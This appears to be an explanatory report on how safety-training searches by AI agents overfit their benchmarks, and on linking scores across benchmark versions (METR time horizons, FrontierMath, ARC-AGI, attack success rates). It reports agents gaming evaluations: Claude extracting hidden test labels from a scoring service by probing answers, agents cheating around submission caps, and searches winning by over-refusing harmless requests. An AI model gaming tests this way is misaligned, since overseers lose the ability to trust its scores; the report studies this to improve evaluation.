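A method can also fit the peculiarities of one benchmark's format. To test this, the researchers had a team of agents optimize a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it made the model worse on another (−11.9%). The researchers then had three teams each optimize a different jailbreak benchmark, and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change was close to zero on benchmarks they had not been optimized for.

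These results show that hiding the questions is not enough. Optimizing several dissimilar benchmarks together seems to have mattered much more. The results don't show adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, because the unseen benchmarks were different tests, not new samples from the same one.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and they proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them on the benchmarks the agents had optimized for. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

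Neither the paper nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see their scores and revise. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upward. Anthropic's figures of 82% to 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for people compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic describes the agents' method as 20% better than the best human proposal.

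The comparison therefore shows that searching with feedback beats a single attempt without it, which is useful but unsurprising. A fairer test would let people revise their methods over as many attempts as the automated researchers had, then score both groups' final choices on data that neither had optimized against.

### Other searches with a separate test

Few other studies report both the score that agents optimized and a fresh one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

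After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 on a data set about which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. The agents never saw the test set's labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data. These two scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers allowed some settings to be tuned on the new data.

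Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method poorly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that repairs a safety failure from a single example. The agent uses Bloom to generate related requests, then adjusts the training mixture and settings over 30 rounds, guided by a validation set made from the same kinds of request. On sycophancy, the trained model failed on 5.3% of generated requests of kinds kept out of training. Its sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, which is an improvement but still far above what the 5.3%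 rate would suggest.

Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which the agents optimized Petri scores directly, across ten kinds of harm at once. Two of these searches lasted a week each, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The true difference is probably larger, because that attempt was chosen from more than 50 using the same audit that scored it.

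| Search | Attempts | Score used for selection | Fresh score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, several benchmarks | About 150 | 82% of gap closed | About 28% on Petri | About 54 points |
| Prompt injection, one benchmark | One team's search | 70.9% of gap closed | 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks | 69 and 83 points |
| Weak-to-strong training | Unlimited submissions | 0.97 | 0.94 on mathematics, 0.47 on coding | 0.03 and 0.50 |
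| A3, sycophancy | 30 rounds | Failures on generated validation set (goal: under 5%) | 5.3% on new generated kinds, 42.0% on outside benchmark | 37 points between the fresh tests |
| Ten harms, 32-billion model | 340 | 21.6 on Petri | None | Unknown |
| Ten harms, 72-billion model | 227 | 38.7 on Petri | None | Unknown |
| Ten failures, early Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 50 | 65% of gap closed on Petri | None | Unknown |

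(The 28% and the gaps are calculated from the published scores, and the rows use different scales.)

Without fresh scores for the last three searches, we can't tell whether their models became safer in general or only under Petri's style of questioning. Those searches are also the most like what a developer would do with a leading model. Each of the other rows gives the result of a single search, so they don't show how the gap grows with the number of attempts. Outside safety, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports the same kind of failure. GEPA, a program that optimizes prompts, made strong gains on an initial set of tasks, but they carried over weakly or negatively when the researchers added new ones.

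### Four ways to arrange the test

These searches used four arrangements, though no study compared them under equal conditions.

A fixed hidden test keeps the same secret questions throughout the search. Chen and colleagues used one in their main experiments, and so did Wen and colleagues. It works badly when agents can submit predictions freely. Anthropic says that Claude extracted test labels from the scoring service, which an agent could do by changing one answer and checking whether the score rises. Requiring a trained model instead of a list of answers prevents this, and using several benchmarks makes a narrow method less likely to score highest.

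A hidden test with limited queries gives the agents fewer scores to learn from. Wen and colleagues capped submissions, but the cheating stopped only when the cap was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. The ten-failure study was stricter, since only the researchers consulted its held-out benchmarks, and only to choose among the leading methods. Feedback rules such as the Ladder or its one-bit version have proven guarantees for many adaptive queries, but none of these safety searches used them.

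When a known generator rebuilds the test each round, every candidate model gets new conversations. The Petri searches worked this way, as does self-play with a changing attacker. But agents can still learn what an unchanging generator and the judge reward. In the week-long searches, the easiest shortcut was to refuse more requests. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.0, more than double the winner's 21.6, but the researchers rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests.

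They had anticipated this and added a check for it, along with checks for incoherent answers, signs that the model recognized the audit, and worse results on any one kind of harm. But the agents searched against the checks too. The 32-billion winner barely passed the refusal check, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit. Such checks also protect only against shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

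A final test from a different generator is the best protection of the four, because the search never receives its scores. The Petri audits in the ten-failure study, A3's outside benchmarks and the new data sets in the weak-to-strong study were tests of this kind, and they revealed losses that did not show up in the optimized scores. But the protection depends on how different the generator is. In the ten-failure study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, wrote the audit scenarios and judged the answers, so every stage may have had the same blind spots.

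A test also can't serve as a final test once people use its results to choose the next method. Petri was the held-out test in the main experiments, but the larger experiments used it as the target, so they had no independent test. Developers who repeat such searches will keep needing new test makers as well as new questions.

An audit can miss serious problems even when nobody has optimized against it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviors involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. If agents start optimizing scores on those tests, Anthropic will again need another way to tell whether the model has improved.

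## Whether scores can be compared across versions

When maintainers bring in new questions or a new test maker, they start a new series of scores. If last year's best model scored 60% on last year's version and this year's best scores 55% on this year's, the newer model may be worse or the newer test may be harder. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how, across the field, each saturated benchmark gives way to a harder one with incomparable scores, so nobody can draw a long-term trend line.

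Versions can differ in more than difficulty. If the new version has a larger share of mathematics questions, a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will score higher, even if no question is easier. A corrected answer key or a new judge changes which answers earn credit, and a new harness can change how well the same model does on the same questions. Maintainers often make several of these changes at once, and readers can't tell from the scores alone how much each one contributed.

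### Re-running old models

The most direct way to link two versions is to run some older models on the new one. The change in their scores shows how much harder the new version is, and maintainers can use it to convert a newer model's score to the old scale.

Suppose model A scored 60% on version 1 and 45% on version 2. A newer model, B, scored 55% on version 2 and never took version 1. Assume that all items within a version are equally hard, and that the chance p of a correct answer follows the logistic model

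p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the items. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then equal θ − b.

1. A's log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 on version 1 and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 on version 2. A's ability is the same both times, so version 2 is harder by 0.61.
2. B's log-odds on version 2 are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.
3. Adding 0.61 gives 0.81, which corresponds to a score of about 69% on version 1.

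Adding A's 15-point drop to B's score would give 70%, close to the logistic model's estimate. But adding 15 points to a score of 90% on version 2 would give an impossible 105%, whereas the logistic model gives 94%.

Now suppose that some of version 1's questions had leaked into A's training data, and that A would otherwise have scored 50%. A's true log-odds on version 1 are then 0, version 2 is harder by only 0.20, and B's score on version 1 should be about 60%. The link overstates B's score by nine points because of A's leaked questions, although B may never have seen any of them. Every later model placed on the old scale through A will have its score inflated by a similar amount. Linking through old models can therefore bring back the overfitting that the new questions were meant to remove.

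Maintainers can partly check for this by re-running several old models. If model C scored 55% on version 1 and 50% on version 2, then version 2 is harder by 0.20 and B's estimated score is 60%. The disagreement between the estimates from A and C suggests that one of these models had seen some questions, or that the new topics suit one better than the other. If all the old models had trained on the same leaked questions, their estimates would agree and the check would miss the problem. Models that finished training before version 1 came out are the safest choice, but they may be unavailable or too weak to get useful scores on version 2.

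The predicted score also depends on the assumption that all items are equally hard. Suppose half of version 1's items are so easy that both models get them all right, and A reaches 60% by solving 20% of the rest. If B's advantage of 0.40 in log-odds applies to the hard half, B solves 27% of it and scores 64% overall, five points less than if all items were equally hard.

### Shared anchor items

Maintainers can also keep some items in both versions. These anchor items put the versions on one scale even if no model has been tested on both, as long as the items are exactly as hard for new models as they were for old ones.

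The main weakness is that the anchor items are the oldest in the test and have had the most time to leak. Suppose a new model scores 55% on the new items and would score 60% on the anchors, but leaked answers raise its anchor score to 70%. Maintainers will conclude that the new items are harder than the anchors by 0.65 in log-odds, when the true difference is 0.20. If another model is then tested only on the new items and scores 55%, they will estimate its score on the old scale as 70% instead of 60%.

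Replacing the anchors (the questions shared between versions) a few at a time limits the damage from any one leak, but each replacement adds another link between versions, with its own error. Keeping the anchors secret helps for longer, though developers who submit models many times can still tune to them.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every item together. Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2021) apply its most complete common form to machine learning. The chance that a model with ability θ gets an item right is

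p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−a(θ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), and c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a four-option question with c = 0.25, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the item right 62.5% of the time.

This removes the need to assume that items are equally hard, and it also shows which items are informative. Cardoso and colleagues applied the method to a standard collection of 72 data sets for testing classifiers. They found that only about 10% were really difficult and that half of the collection was as useful as the whole. A few well-chosen anchors may therefore link two versions as well as many ordinary ones.

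But the method still needs either models that took both versions or items that appear in both. Without this overlap, adding 1 to the ability of every model that took version 2 and to the difficulty of every item in it would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the method would fit the data equally well whether the newer models had improved greatly or not at all.

The method also assumes that a single number captures a model's ability. If a new version moves from puzzles to long coding tasks, and some models are better at puzzles while others are better at coding, the estimated difficulties will depend on which models took both versions. The method doesn't detect leaks either. An item that many models have memorized will look easy, and if only one model has memorized it, that model will look more able than it is.

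### Ratings from pairwise comparisons

A rating system can compare chess players who haven't all faced the same opponents by estimating their strength from wins and losses. Chatbot Arena does this for language models, using votes. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means that the stronger side should win about 64% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues used a related system, Glicko-2, to combine results across data sets, treating each data set as a tournament in which the classifier with the higher estimated ability won each match.

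Ratings don't need fixed questions, so they suit a benchmark whose prompts change every day. But they require that a chain of opponents connect every model to every other, and that a win always mean the same thing. If users ask more coding questions or voters start to prefer shorter answers, this year's ratings reflect a different contest from last year's. A model retired from the site also keeps the rating it earned under the old conditions.

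A rating also measures a model only relative to its opponents. If every current model improved by the same amount, their ratings against one another would not change, and only matches against old, unchanged models would reveal the progress. Rankings have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues use relative rankings to compare models across the fresh question samples in LLMEval-Fair, which can reliably show which model is ahead but not how much models have improved overall.

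### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, links its tasks in another way. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and uses that time as the measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's formula is a form of the logistic model,

p = 1/(1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In principle, METR can add a new task without running any old model on it, because the human time already places it on the scale.

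Time horizons make scores comparable across versions only if tasks that take people longer are consistently harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with item response theory on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

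In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to their tools, or had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The table shows some of the time horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
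| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (4 h 49 min) | 320 | +11% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives 2.3 times, a larger gain than on either suite.

The trend since 2023 also changed. Horizons doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, because the oldest models' estimates fell and the newest models' rose. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the better suite worth this change in what it measures. For the full period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both suites, partly because METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old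 figures in both trends.

METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. On the old tasks, the new software alone changed the horizon of Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Two of the five models in this comparison, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. METR attributes most of the changes in the horizons to the new tasks and to chance. Readers can check that claim only because METR published results with each part changed separately.

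In March, METR corrected its analysis program, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and so overstated the horizons of the strongest models. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, below its original figure, although the model had not changed.

### How much of the horizon is the model

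These figures become less reliable near the top of a test. Claude Opus 4.6, which took the lead on METR's chart in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact.

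METR found several reasons for the uncertainty. When it changed the Opus 4.6 data to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The estimate fell because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to allow for a few failures on easy tasks.

When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems carried over from the old suite. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is also good at similar tasks elsewhere and suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect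 a model's score.

The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take people eight hours or more. It estimated the others, and it thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to see how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not test for a bias that grows with task length, which could occur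 if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. It also kept the tasks fixed, whereas METR's change of tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

METR is fairly open about these limits. METR (2026) says many people overstate the precision of the time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the two suites as separate series and includes a log of corrections. Since May 2026, the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

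Another revision followed on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Scoring tasks like this requires human judgment, whereas the older suite relied on automatic checks. These tasks may better measure real research ability, but a combined score would no longer measure the same thing as before.

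### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

Correcting errors in a benchmark also makes its new scores not directly comparable with its old ones. Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier, which had started with 50.

If every faulty problem had rejected correct answers, a model able to solve half the problems would have scored 29% before the correction. Many of the errors were probably milder, so the effect should be smaller. Maintainers can rescore older models' existing answers where only the answer key was wrong, but they have to run those models again where the question itself was wrong.

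The break between versions hardly affects the main conclusion here. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. Correcting the problems could not plausibly explain a difference that large. But a gain of a few points between the two versions would mean very little, since each problem in the new set is worth 2.3 points.

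The ARC-AGI puzzles changed more fundamentally. Versions 1 and 2 consist of static grid puzzles, while version 3 puts the model in small interactive environments whose rules it has to work out. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on version 1 and 30.16% on version 3. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on version 3, and OpenAI reports that it scored 98.5% on version 1. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is one point on version 1 and more than 32 points on version 3.

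If we treat these scores as proportions of correct answers, the logistic model can link the versions through Opus 5. It predicts that Astra would score 99.3% on version 1, less than a point from the reported figure. This match is weak evidence for the link, because almost any strong model would score close to 100% on version 1. An AI model links two versions well only if its scores on both are far from 0% and 100%.

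A very hard new version can also fail to separate models at first. When version 3 came out, ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.37%, which it later revised to 0.50% for a different model. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish this stagnation, in which the leading models are indistinguishable but the task is far from solved, from true saturation. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when models improve, as version 3 did within months.

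ARC Prize reported 99.9% for Astra on version 3 on the same day as its 62.7%, but with a different harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The lower score came from a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize uses the standard score for like-for-like comparisons. The gain over Opus 5's 30.16% six weeks earlier is about 33 points with the standard score and about 70 with the other. The 99.9% shows what the model can do with software built for it, but it isn't comparable with scores that other models achieved without such software.

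### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Some organizations combine many benchmarks into one index, which lets them replace saturated benchmarks without starting a new series. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as a single item. A model's score can therefore change without anyone testing it again, because new results for other models change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one.

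That revision is tiny compared with the best score's rise of about 15 points a year. Changes in the rate of progress are harder to establish. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and found in November 2026 that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

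For this to show that progress sped up, a point on the index must represent the same improvement before and after October 2025. That is hard to check at the top of the scale, where only the newest models can do the newest tasks and few older results link those tasks to the others. Fithian's finding about METR's tasks shows that equal steps on a plausible scale can differ greatly in difficulty. Several of the newest models were also unreleased, so outsiders couldn't run them on other tests.

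Linking one index to another adds further assumptions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that people who use Epoch's index to extrapolate METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites data from OpenAI and Google about their internal use of AI. Some of the overestimate he describes probably doesn't come from the linking. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that models do much worse when people judge the whole result. Even a perfect link between two tests would miss whatever neither test measures.

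The Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis shows why readers need to know which version a score comes from. When the company moved to version 4.3 in September 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53 (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). By late November, OpenAI was citing version 5.0.1, and several leading models were tied at 62 (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). We can't tell from these scores how much of the nine-point rise came from newer models and how much from changes to the index. Readers also need to know the model's settings, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tied at 62 on a high effort setting but led outright on the maximum one.

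### How rolling benchmarks carry scores forward

Several rolling benchmarks avoid linking scores across versions. LiveBench supports comparisons only within one release, so comparing an old model with a new one means running both on the same release, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws the old model. On LiveCodeBench, fair comparisons use problems newer than both models' training cutoffs. That window moves as new models arrive, so the comparisons don't form a single scale. LLMEval-Fair draws each sample from one bank, which keeps the expected difficulty stable as long as the bank stays the same.

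Replacing questions gradually can hide a change in difficulty. Suppose maintainers replace a sixth of the questions every month with harder ones, and every model scores 12 points lower on the new questions than on the ones they replace. An unchanged model's overall score will fall by only two points in the first month, which looks like noise, but by 12 points after six months. A model released in month six would have to be much better than one released in month zero to get the same score.

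Small sets of new questions also make comparisons less precise. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically indistinguishable if the gap between their scores is no more than 1.96 times its standard error. If the standard error is calculated from the actual number of questions, two models that score around 60% and 55% on 1,000 questions must differ by more than 4.3 points to be distinguishable. With only the 167 questions from the latest month, the threshold rises to 10.6 points. These figures assume that the models' mistakes are independent. Strong models tend to miss the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison can detect smaller gaps.

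Linking adds more noise because each link depends on several scores. In the worked example, if each version had 1,000 items, the standard error of B's converted score would be about 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 if B had taken version 1 directly. With 100 items per version, the converted score's standard error would be about 7.5 points. Errors also build up along a chain. If maintainers linked ten successive sets of 1,000 items, each through one old model that scores about 50%, the score of a model tested on the last set would have a standard error of about seven points on the original scale. Using four old models for every link would cut this to about four points if their errors were independent.

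### Attack success rates over time

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defender, and both usually change between versions. If attacks succeeded 40% of the time last year and 20% this year, the new model may be harder to break, or this year's attackers may be worse. The attackers may also have had fewer attempts, or the judge may have defined success more strictly.

Testers can separate the first two explanations by running both the old and the new attacker against both the old and the new defender. The table shows three invented cases. In each, the result falls from 40% to 20% between last year's test and this year's, so those two results alone aren't enough to distinguish the cases.

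| What happened | Old attacker, old defender | Old attacker, new defender | New attacker, old defender | New attacker, new defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender improved in general | 40% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| The attacker got weaker | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The defender learned to resist the old attacker | 40% | 2% | 22% | 20% |

In the first case, the new attacker is stronger, and the defender has improved equally against both. The log-odds of a successful attack fall by 1.79 with either attacker, so a single measure of the defender's strength describes the change well. In the second case, the defender has not improved. In the third, it has improved greatly against the old attacker but hardly at all against the new one. This suggests overfitting to the old attacker, and a test that only repeated last year's attacks would make the new model look almost perfectly safe.

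Developers could fill in such a grid fairly easily with automated attackers. OpenAI did part of this when it compared earlier and later versions of GPT-Red and found the later ones stronger. That rules out a weakening attacker as the reason success rates fell during GPT-Red's training. It leaves open the third possibility, because attackers from one program may all use similar methods. Testing that possibility requires an attacker that someone else built and the defender never trained against.

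The old attacker also has to search for new prompts to use against the new defender, because attacks made for one model often fail on another. Testers should therefore keep the attacker program and give it the same number of attempts as before. They also need to keep the old defender running, which is a problem when companies retire models, and to have one judge score all four combinations. If the judge became stricter about what counts as harmful between versions, the success rate would rise for the new defender alone.

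Human attackers are harder to hold constant. A contest with larger prizes attracts more skilled people, and contestants learn from methods published since the last contest. To test whether a new model is safer, organizers could give the same contestants both the old and new models, unlabeled and in random order, with equal time for each.
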